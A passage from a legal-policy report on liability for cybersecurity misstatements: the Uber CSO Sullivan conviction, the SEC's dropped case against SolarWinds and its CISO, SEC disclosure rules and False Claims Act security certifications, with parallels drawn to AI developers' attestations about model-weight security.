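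A companion section defines "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, including by making misleading statements or by withholding or concealing information. The *Appendix* (2026) to Sullivan's Supreme Court petition contains the instructions and orders of the trial judge, William Orrick. He told the jury that a substantial intention to obstruct was enough, even if obstruction was not the defendant's only or main aim and the attempt failed. Wanting to protect customers' data or spare Uber embarrassment was therefore no defence if Sullivan also meant to keep information from the FTC.

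For misprision, prosecutors had to prove five things:

1. Somebody committed a federal felony.
2. The defendant knew about it.
3. The defendant knew that the conduct was a federal felony.
4. The defendant did not report it to federal authorities.
5. The defendant took some active step to conceal it.

The felony was the hackers' crime of entering Uber's computers without permission and taking data. One of them, Vasile Mereacre, had pleaded guilty to it. It was hard for Sullivan to argue that he had not known this was a felony, because as a prosecutor he had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that gave the maximum sentence as five years.

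Because of the fifth element, the misprision law does not create a general duty to report crime, and an executive who learns of a hack does not break it just by staying silent. Orrick found that the payment and the non-disclosure agreement could count as active concealment, especially the clause that forbade the hackers to speak. Misprision, unlike obstruction, doesn't require a pending investigation.

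The jury convicted Sullivan on both counts after a four-week trial. He faced up to five years for obstruction and three for misprision, and prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, SecurityWeek reported. In May 2023 Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Orrick warned that he would send the next defendant in a similar case to prison, "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

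### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025, in an opinion by Judge Margaret McKeown. In November the panel issued an amended opinion with the same result, and the court declined to rehear the case with a larger group of judges.

Sullivan's main argument was that Orrick should have granted his request to tell jurors that they must find a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Supreme Court had required such a link under a similar statute in *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), holding that conduct must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with a proceeding and that the defendant must know it is likely to do so. The Court gave the example of a man who lies to his wife about where he was during a crime, hoping that she will repeat the story if an FBI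 agent ever interviews her. The man wants to obstruct justice, but his lie has so weak a link to any court proceeding that the Court doubted Congress had meant to punish it.

McKeown rejected the argument mainly because of precedent. In *United States v. Bhagat* (2006), the Ninth Circuit had held that judges need not add a nexus instruction in section 1505 cases. Her panel could depart from that decision only if later Supreme Court rulings were clearly irreconcilable with it, and those rulings concerned other statutes. She also reasoned that the instructions already implied a nexus, because there was only one proceeding, Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he had intentionally tried to obstruct it.

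Sullivan also wanted the jury told that it could convict him of withholding information only if he personally had a legal duty to give it to the FTC. The FTC had addressed its questions to Uber, so the duty to answer was the company's. McKeown did not decide whether he was right about the law, because she was sure that the jury would have convicted him anyway. Under section 2(b) of the criminal code, a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is as guilty as if he had done it himself. Jurors who believed that Sullivan had withheld information about the breach to obstruct the investigation must also have believed that he caused Uber to withhold it. On that reasoning, an executive can commit obstruction through the company's failure to answer, even if only the company had a duty to answer.

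On the misprision charge, Sullivan's lawyers argued that the non-disclosure agreement authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so they had committed no felony for him to conceal. McKeown rejected this, writing that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". The hacking statute applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and she read the present tense to mean that permission must exist at the moment of access.

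She thought that letting companies authorise access retroactively would also harm honest researchers, because a company might then withdraw permission retroactively and criminalise testing that was lawful when it was done. Under such a rule, thieves could also demand a change in the bounty terms as part of their ransom. She left open whether a bug bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

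Sullivan also argued that he had at least believed the agreement made the access lawful. The judges thought a jury could reasonably disbelieve him, because an agreement honestly meant to authorise the access would have described what the hackers did, and this one left out the download. A year later, in his email to Khosrowshahi, Sullivan still called the hackers "unauthorized".

### The Supreme Court petition

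In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear the nexus question. His lawyers could point to a split between appeals courts, since the Second and Seventh Circuits require a nexus under section 1505 and the Sixth had followed the Ninth in rejecting one. In the Second Circuit's case, an investment banker told colleagues to clear out old files under the bank's document policy while the SEC was investigating. The court overturned his conviction because the jury instructions had not explained the nexus properly.

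The government had already conceded, in a letter to the Ninth Circuit in May 2024, that section 1505 does require a nexus. It repeated the concession to the Supreme Court in May 2026, but argued that Orrick's instructions had conveyed the requirement well enough and that a fuller instruction would not have changed the verdict. Sauer, Duva and Laing stressed in their *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that Sullivan had authorised Uber to send the FTC a "categorically false statement" about the security of its data.

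Sullivan's lawyers had the stronger argument on the wording of the instructions. Trying to obstruct an investigation is different from doing something likely to obstruct it, and Orrick did not instruct the jury to consider likely effects. In their *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello also asked how jurors could have found an implied requirement that the government had denied at trial.

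It is less likely that the nexus instruction would have changed the outcome for Sullivan. A false answer about encryption would obviously tend to mislead an agency that is investigating encryption. The payment to the hackers is more ambiguous, because it also served to get the stolen data deleted. When Orrick refused to overturn the verdict in January 2023, he called three pieces of evidence "key" to Sullivan's obstructive conduct: the plan to use the bug bounty, the non-disclosure agreement and the payment. Some jurors may have relied on those alone, and the instruction could have mattered to them.

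The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026. Its *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons, and such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. The circuit's model jury instructions for section 1505 still contained no nexus element in March 2026, although the government suggested that judges might add one in future cases where appropriate.

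### Scapegoat or cover-up

The prosecution divided security professionals, Axios reported. Sullivan's defenders say that he was doing his job in a crisis and that prosecutors blamed one man for the company's decision. His lawyers say that 31 other employees, including Kalanick, knew about the incident as it unfolded, and according to the petition Kalanick approved the payment. Clark, a lawyer, had advised that Uber could treat the theft as a bug bounty. The team recorded its work in detail, nobody leaked the data, and deciding what to disclose was the legal department's job. Yet Uber avoided prosecution partly by helping the government convict Sullivan.

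His lawyers also point out that the FTC never asked about the bug bounty programme. The agency's lead lawyer testified that the programme "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation, and Uber had not disclosed the details of more than 100 earlier bounties. But the FTC had asked about any unauthorised access to personal data. An ordinary bounty, for a flaw that a researcher has found and reported, might not involve such access. This one did, so the FTC's question covered it even though it was called a bounty.

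The two sides disagree about what Uber's lawyers knew. According to the petition, one of the two in-house lawyers who knew about the incident was managing Uber's response to the FTC. Prosecutors said after the sentencing that Sullivan had withheld the breach from all the lawyers handling or overseeing that response. On this point, the appeals court said only that Sullivan had not told the general counsel. Sullivan had also held the title of deputy general counsel since August 2016, which weakens the argument that disclosure was another department's responsibility.

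Both sides can quote Orrick's remarks at sentencing. He said that the non-disclosure agreement "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem, and also that anyone who saw the case as a matter of judgment calls did "not understand what happened". His earlier order had treated the agreement as evidence of concealment, but on the request for an acquittal he had to read the evidence in the government's favour and ask what a reasonable jury could find. He also refused Sullivan's request for a new trial, on which he could weigh the evidence for himself.

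Tech Newsday's *Ex-Uber CSO convicted of cover-up in 2016 data breach* (2022) reports that the jury heard and rejected the argument that other executives knew and were responsible. Their knowledge may be a reason to ask why prosecutors did not charge them, but it doesn't make a false statement to the FTC true. Sullivan's account also doesn't easily explain why he insisted on a false sentence in the agreement and later misled his own chief executive. The secrecy may also have harmed people outside Uber. Prosecutors said that Sullivan knew the hackers were extorting other companies, and that after the cover-up the hackers broke into the training company Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data.

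### Weak security and public claims

Uber's security had serious faults in 2016. The company still kept AWS keys in its code two years after a hacker had found one there, and some of its stored data was unencrypted. After the second breach, engineers discovered that Uber had not changed a key to its backup data since 2013, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber's Hidden Data Hack Draws Novel Criminal Charge*. Sullivan was not convicted of allowing these faults. If he had reported the theft to the FTC on 15 November 2016, the faults would probably have led to a tougher settlement for Uber, but he would not have had to answer for concealing the theft.

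The convictions do not make optimistic publicity a crime either. Suppose the CISO of a frontier developer writes on the company's website that two people must approve every access to the model weights, knowing that this is false. The FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, but section 1505 would not apply if no federal proceeding was pending. It could apply if the FTC opened an investigation and the CISO, knowing of it, tried to mislead the agency by approving a written answer that repeated the claim. Whether a review before a training run would count as an agency proceeding is a separate question, but a review by a private organisation would not count.

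Such a CISO could be charged with misprision even if there were no investigation. If thieves copied the weights and the CISO paid them to sign a statement that they had taken nothing, the payment and the statement could count as active steps to conceal a hacking felony. Sullivan's case did not settle how far an executive is personally liable for describing weak security as strong when no agency has asked. The SEC's later charges against the CISO of SolarWinds were closer to that issue.

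## The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, 2018 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for monitoring computer networks, and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The agency had never before brought intentional fraud charges over cybersecurity disclosures, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*. The SEC accused Brown of endorsing a page on the company's website that described its security as much better than he knew it to be. This alleged conduct was closer to everyday corporate life than Sullivan's concealment of a theft from an agency that was investigating his employer.

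In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over that page go ahead. The SEC dropped them in November 2025, before trial, so no court has decided whether the page was false or whether Brown meant to deceive anyone.

### The Security Statement and the internal messages

SolarWinds posted the page, which it called its Security Statement, in late 2017, a few months after Brown joined as vice-president for security and architecture. (He became CISO in 2021.) Business customers often ask suppliers about their security, and the page gave SolarWinds a standard answer. The statement was still online when the company sold shares to the public in October 2018.

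The SEC challenged five claims on the page. SolarWinds said it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing cyber risk from the US standards agency, and built its software through a secure development process. It also said it monitored its networks, enforced strong passwords and controlled access to its systems. The claims about passwords and access became the most important because they were specific and the SEC had substantial evidence against them.

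SolarWinds said that it set employees' access to sensitive data on a "least privilege necessary basis". This means that each person gets only the access their job requires, so that a thief who steals one employee's login can't reach much. The company also said that its practices "enforce the use of complex passwords" and that it stored passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.

According to the SEC, SolarWinds gave out administrator rights freely for years. In 2018 an engineer warned that the company's remote-access system let people connect from devices SolarWinds did not manage. He called the set-up "not very secure" in a presentation that reached Brown, and wrote that someone who exploited it "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". In slides from October 2018, the month of the share sale, Brown described the company's critical assets as "in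 a very vulnerable state". In a 2019 presentation, he called access to critical systems and data "inappropriate".

The best-known evidence about passwords came from an outside security researcher, who told SolarWinds in November 2019 that he had found the login for one of its download servers in a public GitHub repository. The password was "solarwinds123". The SEC also alleged that the company had failed to enforce its password rules on other systems.

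A year later, an information security manager wrote to a colleague, "We're so far from being a security minded company."

The allegation about administrator rights is harder to explain away than the rest of this evidence, because a company that routinely gives people more access than they need isn't following least privilege. Security chiefs often stress danger in internal slides, partly because they are competing for money. A manager's exasperated message does not show that any particular statement on the website was false, and one bad password may show only that somebody broke a rule.

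### The Sunburst attack

In an attack that became known as Sunburst, Russian intelligence operatives got into SolarWinds' network and inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, its network-monitoring software. About 18,000 customers received the compromised software in 2020 (Knowles 2025, *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds And CISO*). The attackers then targeted a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments. The SEC alleged that the intruders had first entered in January 2019 through the remote-access system that the engineer had warned about.

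In the spring of 2020 a federal agency that used Orion found the software contacting an unknown website, and in October another customer, a cybersecurity company, reported similar activity. SolarWinds investigated both reports without finding the cause. On 12 December an executive at another cybersecurity company told SolarWinds' chief executive about the malicious code, and SolarWinds announced the attack to investors two days later.

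The fraud claims over the Security Statement did not depend on proof that a weak password or excessive access rights had let the Russians in. If SolarWinds misdescribed its controls to people buying its shares in 2019, the description was false then, however the attackers got in. But the attack gave the SEC a reason to read the company's internal messages and made those messages look much worse.

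### The claims that survived

Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on 18 July 2024. SolarWinds and Brown had asked him to dismiss the whole case, so he took the SEC's factual allegations as true.

He found that the allegations about the Security Statement could amount to fraud. If the SEC was right about administrator rights, he wrote, SolarWinds had made sustained misrepresentations about access, "many amounting to flat falsehoods". He also thought the allegations about passwords were adequate. Those two topics were enough for the fraud claims to proceed, so the SEC did not also have to win on software development, network monitoring and the NIST framework at that stage.

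SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers, not for investors. Engelmayer rejected this argument because anyone could read a public website and investors look at what a company tells its customers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with shareholders may be making a statement to investors when it publishes a pre-training attestation or a summary of one, even if it wrote the document for a safety reviewer.

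The judge readily accepted the SEC's argument that the false statement was material. SolarWinds sold software that runs deep inside other organisations' networks, and its customers cared a great deal about whether they could trust it, so a reasonable investor would want to know that the company did not control access to its own systems. The same statement might not have been material for a company whose sales depended less on its security, such as a furniture maker.

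The SEC's case for scienter rested on Brown. He was responsible for the Security Statement and promoted it, and he had received or written many of the warnings. The judge held that these facts supported an inference that Brown knew the page was misleading or was reckless about it, and he attributed Brown's state of mind to the company. The SEC did not have to combine one employee's knowledge with another's words, because it alleged that Brown had both known the facts and approved the page. A developer would be in a similar position if a rule required the person who receives its security reports to sign its attestation.

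Another fraud claim, known as scheme liability, also survived. It applies to people who take part in a deceptive course of conduct, and making a false statement alone is usually not enough. Knowles notes that the claim went forward because Brown had allegedly also distributed and promoted the statement.

The judge dismissed several of the claims that SolarWinds misled investors about its cybersecurity, but the SEC kept its fraud claims over the Security Statement against both defendants. Some summaries make this easy to miss. The law firm McGuireWoods, for example, describes the judge as having dismissed the claims that SolarWinds made misleading statements about its "cybersecurity preparedness and risks", although the Security Statement was itself a statement about preparedness.

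### Press releases, risk warnings and the first report of the attack

The SEC also challenged press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds said that it "places a premium on the security of its products" and Brown talked about the company's "heavy-duty hygiene". Engelmayer dismissed the claims based on these statements, which he considered puffery because they contained nothing definite about what SolarWinds did. Brown's alleged knowledge was the same on the podcasts as when he approved the Security Statement, so the difference in outcome came entirely from the wording.

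The next group of claims concerned the risk factors, the section of a company's filings that warns investors what could go wrong. SolarWinds had warned that hackers, including foreign states, might get into its systems and that it might fail to anticipate or stop them. The SEC called this boilerplate and argued that SolarWinds should have disclosed its known weaknesses, or at least told investors that its risk was higher than normal.

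Engelmayer thought the warning was adequate because SolarWinds had described the danger in "stark and dire terms" and securities law did not require it to list its weak points. He observed that too much detail could help attackers and might also mislead investors about the risks the company had left out. A frontier AI developer could make the same argument for keeping weaknesses in the security of its model weights out of public filings.

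The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated the warning after the two customers' reports in 2020. The Ninth Circuit had let investors sue Alphabet on a related theory, but Google already knew about its software flaw when Alphabet filed its reports. SolarWinds had two unexplained incidents, and the judge did not think the company had to connect them before it understood them. He thought the SEC was judging the events of 2020 in hindsight.

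He took the same view of SolarWinds' first filing about Sunburst, on 14 December 2020, which said the malicious code "could potentially allow an attacker to compromise the server" running Orion. Taken alone, "could" does look like an understatement, and the SEC objected to it because by then Brown had allegedly linked the code to the earlier incidents, in which somebody had used it.

Engelmayer read the filing as a whole. When SolarWinds made it, the company had known about the malicious code for two days and was still investigating. It disclosed that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the code and that the attack appeared to be the work of a foreign state. Investors understood how bad the news was, and the share price fell by about a sixth that day. He dismissed the claims over that filing and the follow-up filed three days later.

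The court was more lenient toward a statement made in an emergency than toward one that stayed on a website for three years. SolarWinds had plenty of time to check the Security Statement against the facts, and an AI developer preparing for a training run would usually have time to check its own statements too.

### Why accounting controls do not include cybersecurity

The SEC's most ambitious claim did not require any false statement. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act obliges public companies to keep "a system of internal accounting controls". Among other things, these controls must give reasonable assurance that people have access to the company's assets only as management has authorised. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were among its most valuable assets, and that the company broke the law by protecting them too poorly to control access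 to them.

With this power, the SEC would not have had to show that SolarWinds misled anyone, or that anyone intended to. It would have turned a law about bookkeeping into a general duty for public companies to have decent cybersecurity. Model weights are a valuable asset, so a listed AI developer that let too many employees copy them might have violated securities law even if it had made no statements about security.

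Some companies had already settled charges based on this theory. In June 2024, a month before the ruling, the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay about $2.1 million to settle SEC charges over its response to a 2021 ransomware attack, including a charge of deficient accounting controls. The companies that settled didn't ask a judge to decide whether the theory was right, but SolarWinds did.

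Engelmayer began with the word "accounting". Congress had not required a system of internal controls in general. It had required internal *accounting* controls, which he took to mean the checks that keep a company's financial records accurate and complete. The neighbouring parts of the provision support him. They require controls to ensure that:

- the company carries out transactions as management authorised;
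- it records transactions so that it can prepare proper financial statements and account for its assets;
- it compares those records with the assets it actually has, at reasonable intervals.

The phrase about access to assets appears in the middle of that list, where it most naturally refers to things like stopping an employee from taking money or stock without anyone recording it. A password on a software server protects an asset, but companies don't use it to check their books.

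The provision's history supported the same reading. Congress passed it in 1977, as part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after investigators discovered that American companies had been paying bribes from secret funds and disguising the payments in their accounts. Legislators wanted records that would reveal such payments. Engelmayer found no evidence that they also meant to let the SEC supervise every measure a company uses to protect something valuable.

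He reasoned that if the SEC were right to count any safeguard for any asset as an accounting control, it could regulate background checks on night watchmen and the choice of padlocks for storage sheds. It could even regulate safety at water parks, since an accident would damage customer goodwill, which is also an asset. He agreed that cybersecurity controls are vitally important, but said this did not make them accounting controls.

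The argument from the text is strong, but the boundary is not always clear, because some cybersecurity does protect financial records. If anyone in a company could log in to the ledger and change the figures, that would be a failure of accounting controls, even if the remedy were a better password. The ruling doesn't stop the SEC from bringing such a case. On Engelmayer's reading, however, the SEC cannot extend accounting-controls claims to source code, and there is no obvious reason model weights would be different.

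The remaining claim involved disclosure controls, the procedures by which a company gets important information to the people who write its filings. SolarWinds had a plan for staff to score the severity of each security incident and report serious ones to top executives. The SEC alleged that staff had scored the two customer reports in 2020 too low, so that the executives who decided what to disclose were not properly informed of them.

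Engelmayer accepted, for the sake of argument, that staff had made mistakes. But he wrote that "errors happen without systemic deficiencies", and that the SEC had not explained what was wrong with the plan itself. The two misjudged incidents it had identified were not enough to show that the company lacked a reasonable system.

Together, the two rulings on controls narrowed the SEC's case to what SolarWinds had said. The agency could punish the company for falsely describing its access controls, but could not use these provisions to punish it for having poor ones.

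### The SEC drops the case

Both sides then gathered evidence and took testimony. In April 2025 the defendants asked Engelmayer to rule for them without a trial, arguing that the evidence showed the Security Statement was true. He never ruled on the request. On 2 July the parties told him they had reached a settlement in principle and needed time for the paperwork and for the SEC's commissioners to vote on it. They did not disclose the terms.

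On 20 November 2025 the parties filed the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) instead of a settlement. The SEC agreed to dismiss the case "with prejudice", so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any right to recover their legal costs from the government or to sue the SEC over the case. According to a database at NYU, the court approved the request for dismissal.

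The document misdates Engelmayer's ruling to 18 July 2025, which would place it after the settlement in principle. The legal citation in the same sentence has the correct year, 2024.

The SEC's (2025) announcement said only that it had dismissed the case "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods suggests two possible reasons: the SEC may have doubted that it could prove its remaining claims at trial, or its new leadership may have wanted a different approach to cybersecurity. David Hirsch, who led the SEC's crypto and cyber unit when it filed the suit, worked on the firm's analysis, which gives it some insight into the SEC's possible doubts about its claims. But he had left the agency before the dismissal and relied on public information. Knowles sees the decision as part of the SEC's declared return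 "back to basics", in which it focuses less on novel theories and more on harm to ordinary investors.

Either explanation could be right, and the dismissal is poor evidence for both. It does not vindicate the Security Statement, because nobody ruled on the evidence. Engelmayer's opinion still stands. Other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but they may find it persuasive, and it is the most detailed discussion by a court of a company's published claims about its own security. The SEC gave up its chance to appeal, so no higher court will use this case to decide what "accounting controls" means.

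### The shareholders' suits

Investors had already recovered money over the Security Statement on SolarWinds' website. They sued in Texas in January 2021, within weeks of the attack, citing the statement and the "solarwinds123" password. In March 2022 Judge Robert Pitman allowed their fraud claims against SolarWinds and Brown to proceed. The company settled for $26 million, paid by its insurers, without admitting wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in 2023, a few months before the SEC sued.

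Two federal judges separately thought that the allegations about the Security Statement could amount to fraud, though neither had to decide whether they were true. The outcome of the investors' suit suggests that a company can be liable for such a page whether or not the SEC chooses to sue.

Pension funds sued SolarWinds's directors in Delaware, where the company was incorporated, accusing them of failing to supervise cybersecurity. The funds alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without hearing a report on the subject. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2022. He thought the board's oversight had been poor, but Delaware law holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and the funds had not shown that. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

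The shareholders who sued over false statements received $26 million, while those who sued over neglect received nothing. The suits also differed in other ways, since Delaware law makes claims against directors especially hard to win. But in both the Delaware court and Engelmayer's, it was much harder to establish liability for weak security than for describing that security falsely.

### The SEC's disclosure rules

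While it was investigating SolarWinds, the SEC wrote new cybersecurity rules for public companies. It adopted them in July 2023 by a vote of three to two, and they began to apply that December, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. After *Macquarie*, a company can often protect itself from investors' suits by saying nothing about its security, but the 2023 rules partly remove that option.

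Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The US attorney general can postpone a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

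The other, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, governs annual reports. Companies must describe how they assess and manage material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and which managers are responsible. They do not have to rate their own security or list its weaknesses. A company with mediocre protections can comply by describing its process accurately, but an exaggerated description is a false statement in an official filing. SolarWinds' argument that it had been addressing customers would fail there, because annual reports are addressed to investors.

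Both rules have powerful critics. In 2025 banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. According to LexBlog's summary, they argued that public reports undermine the confidential channels through which companies warn the government and potential victims. They also said that the procedure for delaying a report is too narrow and complicated, and that it interferes with responses to attacks and police investigations. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has proposed simplifying Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

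Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025, has opened all of Regulation S-K to review. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked the public for suggestions by 13 April 2026 and said the aim was to avoid forcing companies to disclose immaterial information. The review may eventually reach Item 106, the cybersecurity provision. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November proposal mainly about executives' pay, would amend six items of Regulation S-K but not Item 106.

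Knowles thinks the current SEC is unlikely to prioritize enforcing the cyber rules, but points out that private litigants can use the disclosures to support fraud claims. A company that writes a careless Item 106 description because it expects no SEC enforcement may therefore still face a shareholder lawsuit.

### Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast

In October 2024, three months after Engelmayer's ruling, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that the Sunburst attackers had also targeted. The SEC accused the companies of playing down the attacks, and they settled without admitting or denying its findings.

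| Company | What the SEC found misleading | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unisys | Described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Said attackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails, but knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Knew of the intrusion but described cyber risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
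| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the attackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

The finding against Unisys is the easiest to defend. Unlike SolarWinds in the summer of 2020, Unisys allegedly knew that intruders had taken its data and still wrote as if this were only a possibility. The case against Avaya is less clear because its statement about emails was apparently true. The SEC had to argue that omitting the 145 files made the statement a half-truth and that investors would have cared about the files, which depends on what was in them.

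Commissioners Hester Peirce and Uyeda dissented. They accused the SEC of "playing Monday morning quarterback" (criticising decisions with hindsight) and of basing its charges on details that didn't matter to investors. They also treated the companies as victims of a crime. Knowles recalls that observers took the dissent as a sign of how the SEC's priorities would change if Donald Trump won the election the following month.

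None of the four companies contested the charges in court, so the penalties show what the SEC could obtain in 2024 but are very weak evidence of how a judge would have ruled. Engelmayer's ruling on SolarWinds' risk factors suggests that Check Point, in particular, might have had a reasonable defence.

### Would such suits punish candour?

The SolarWinds case alarmed security officers more than any of these settlements did. By July 2024 the SEC's approach had caused "significant angst" among companies and security practitioners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* (2024). Security chiefs were among the four groups that filed briefs supporting SolarWinds' request to dismiss the case.

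The security officers' main objection was that the case would discourage internal criticism. A security team can only fix the problems that people report, and engineers report them bluntly, often before anyone knows how serious they are. The SEC had used such messages as evidence of fraud. The officers argued that engineers who expected to see their words in a complaint would soften them or make a phone call instead. Managers would then know less about the company's weaknesses, and the company would be easier to attack.

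The objection is also about fairness. A CISO seldom controls the budget, the engineering schedule or the marketing department. Under the SEC's theory, a CISO who documents a weakness, asks for money to fix it and is turned down has created evidence of personal knowledge that would not exist if the CISO had never looked. McGuireWoods reports that many American CISOs reconsidered their own legal exposure after the suit.

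The SEC replied that SolarWinds could discuss its weaknesses internally as frankly as it liked, provided it did not tell the public something different. When the agency announced the case, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, told companies to "level with investors about known concerns".

The SEC has the better argument on principle. The engineers' messages were lawful, but they mattered because they contradicted a specific claim that SolarWinds had chosen to publish. The company could have removed the contradiction by changing its website to say that it was working towards least privilege, or by leaving the sentence out. Fraud cases have always relied on internal documents to show what people knew, and an exception for cybersecurity would protect the executives who had received the clearest warnings.

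But Grewal's advice went further than the law. Engelmayer held that the risk factors SolarWinds gave investors did not have to include its known weaknesses. That part of his ruling addresses some of the security officers' fears, since a company can keep a frank list of its flaws and publish only a general warning. The SEC's original case would have made that much harder, because it treated internal criticism as something the company should have disclosed.

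The practical worry remains after the ruling, because a lawsuit can do harm without succeeding. Brown spent two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped the case. Lawyers who read Engelmayer's opinion will tell clients to be more careful in their public claims, but they may also tell them to put fewer criticisms in writing, which takes less effort and is much harder for outsiders to notice. There is no good public measure of how often companies have done this since 2023. The recklessness standard discourages executives from ignoring warnings, but it has less effect when a company has arranged for few warnings to reach them.

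The problem would be acute for an attestation on model weights, because the most useful evidence about weight security comes from people who try to steal the weights with the developer's permission. If such a team succeeded and the CISO then signed a statement that "only authorised staff can copy the weights", the team's report would be the best evidence against the CISO. A developer that feared this might hire a less aggressive team or none. A reviewer could reduce this incentive by requiring the tests and asking the developer to attach the results, including unrepaired flaws, to a confidential version of the attestation. The CISO would then have no reason to fear the report, because the attestation would already contain its findings.

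## Signed security certifications to government, 2019 to 2026

SolarWinds published its Security Statement on its website for anyone to read, whereas a defence contractor reports its security to one customer, the Pentagon, as a score against a list of 110 controls. If the contractor bills the Pentagon after reporting a false score, the Justice Department can treat the invoices as fraud under the False Claims Act. Several companies have paid millions of dollars to settle such cases, and in most of them nobody alleged a hack.

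### How weak security becomes a false claim

Congress passed the Act during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. Suppose a company repairs radios for the Army today under a contract that also requires it to encrypt the technical drawings it receives. It repairs the radios well and sends a bill every month, but it leaves the drawings unencrypted.

The monthly bill is the claim, and leaving the drawings unencrypted would by itself only break the contract. The company at fault does not have to send the bill itself. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining firm that supplied parts to the Pentagon's main contractors, settled allegations that it had caused the submission of false claims by protecting drawings of the parts too weakly, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

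The government then has to show that the claim was false, even though the bill may be accurate about the radios. If the company has signed a statement that it encrypts the drawings, the government can easily identify the falsehood. If the company has said nothing about encryption, the government must argue that the bill itself was misleading.

The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for therapy without disclosing that some of its staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The bills used codes for specific services, so the Court considered them half-truths. The Court did not decide whether every bill implies that the sender has obeyed every term of its contract, so the radio company could argue that an invoice for "radio repair" implies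 nothing about drawings.

Prosecutors can avoid that problem if the company lied to win the contract. Under a theory called fraudulent inducement, the original lie makes the later bills false, even if they describe the work accurately.

*Escobar* also made materiality harder to prove. The Court called the standard "demanding" and held that the government cannot meet it just by labelling a rule a condition of payment. Otherwise, a clinic that had agreed to buy American-made staplers would commit fraud if it bought foreign ones and then billed for therapy. How officials respond to violations is better evidence. If they usually refuse to pay contractors who break a rule, the rule is probably material. If they knew about a violation and paid the bill in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the rule was not material.

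In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that knowledge under the Act depends on what defendants believed when they submitted their claims. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public insurance programmes. Whistleblowers alleged that the pharmacies reported their full retail prices while selling to many customers at a discount. A lower court had ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase to mean retail prices, whatever the pharmacies themselves thought, and the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning.

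If the radio company's managers thought the contract required them to encrypt the drawings, a lawyer's different reading afterwards would not protect them from liability. A manager who sincerely misread the contract would have a defence, unless the mistake was reckless.

On top of triple damages, a company that loses at trial owes a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, that penalty was between about $14,300 and $28,600. The radio company would therefore owe more than $570,000 in penalties for forty monthly bills, even if the court could not put a value on the missing encryption.

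A successful whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the Justice Department takes over the suit, and usually 25 to 30 per cent if the whistleblower litigates alone.

### The 110-point score and the annual affirmation

Contracts that involve sensitive but unclassified defence information usually require the company to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency. The requirements cover, for example, who can log in, how the company encrypts data and how it responds to an attack.

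To calculate its score, a contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it has not met. It loses five points for the most dangerous gaps, which could let an attacker take over the network or steal defence information. The lowest possible score is -203. The contractor enters its score in a Pentagon database that contracting officials can consult. It also needs a system security plan that describes its network and explains how it meets each requirement.

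The rule that introduced these scores in 2020 set no minimum. A contractor could honestly report a poor score with a date by which it expected to reach 110, although its contract might already require the missing controls. It might have lost business by doing so, and at first the Pentagon checked few of the scores itself.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) adds more checks. It has three levels:

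- Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, which companies assess for themselves every year.
- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Some companies may assess themselves, but others need an outside assessor, in both cases every three years.
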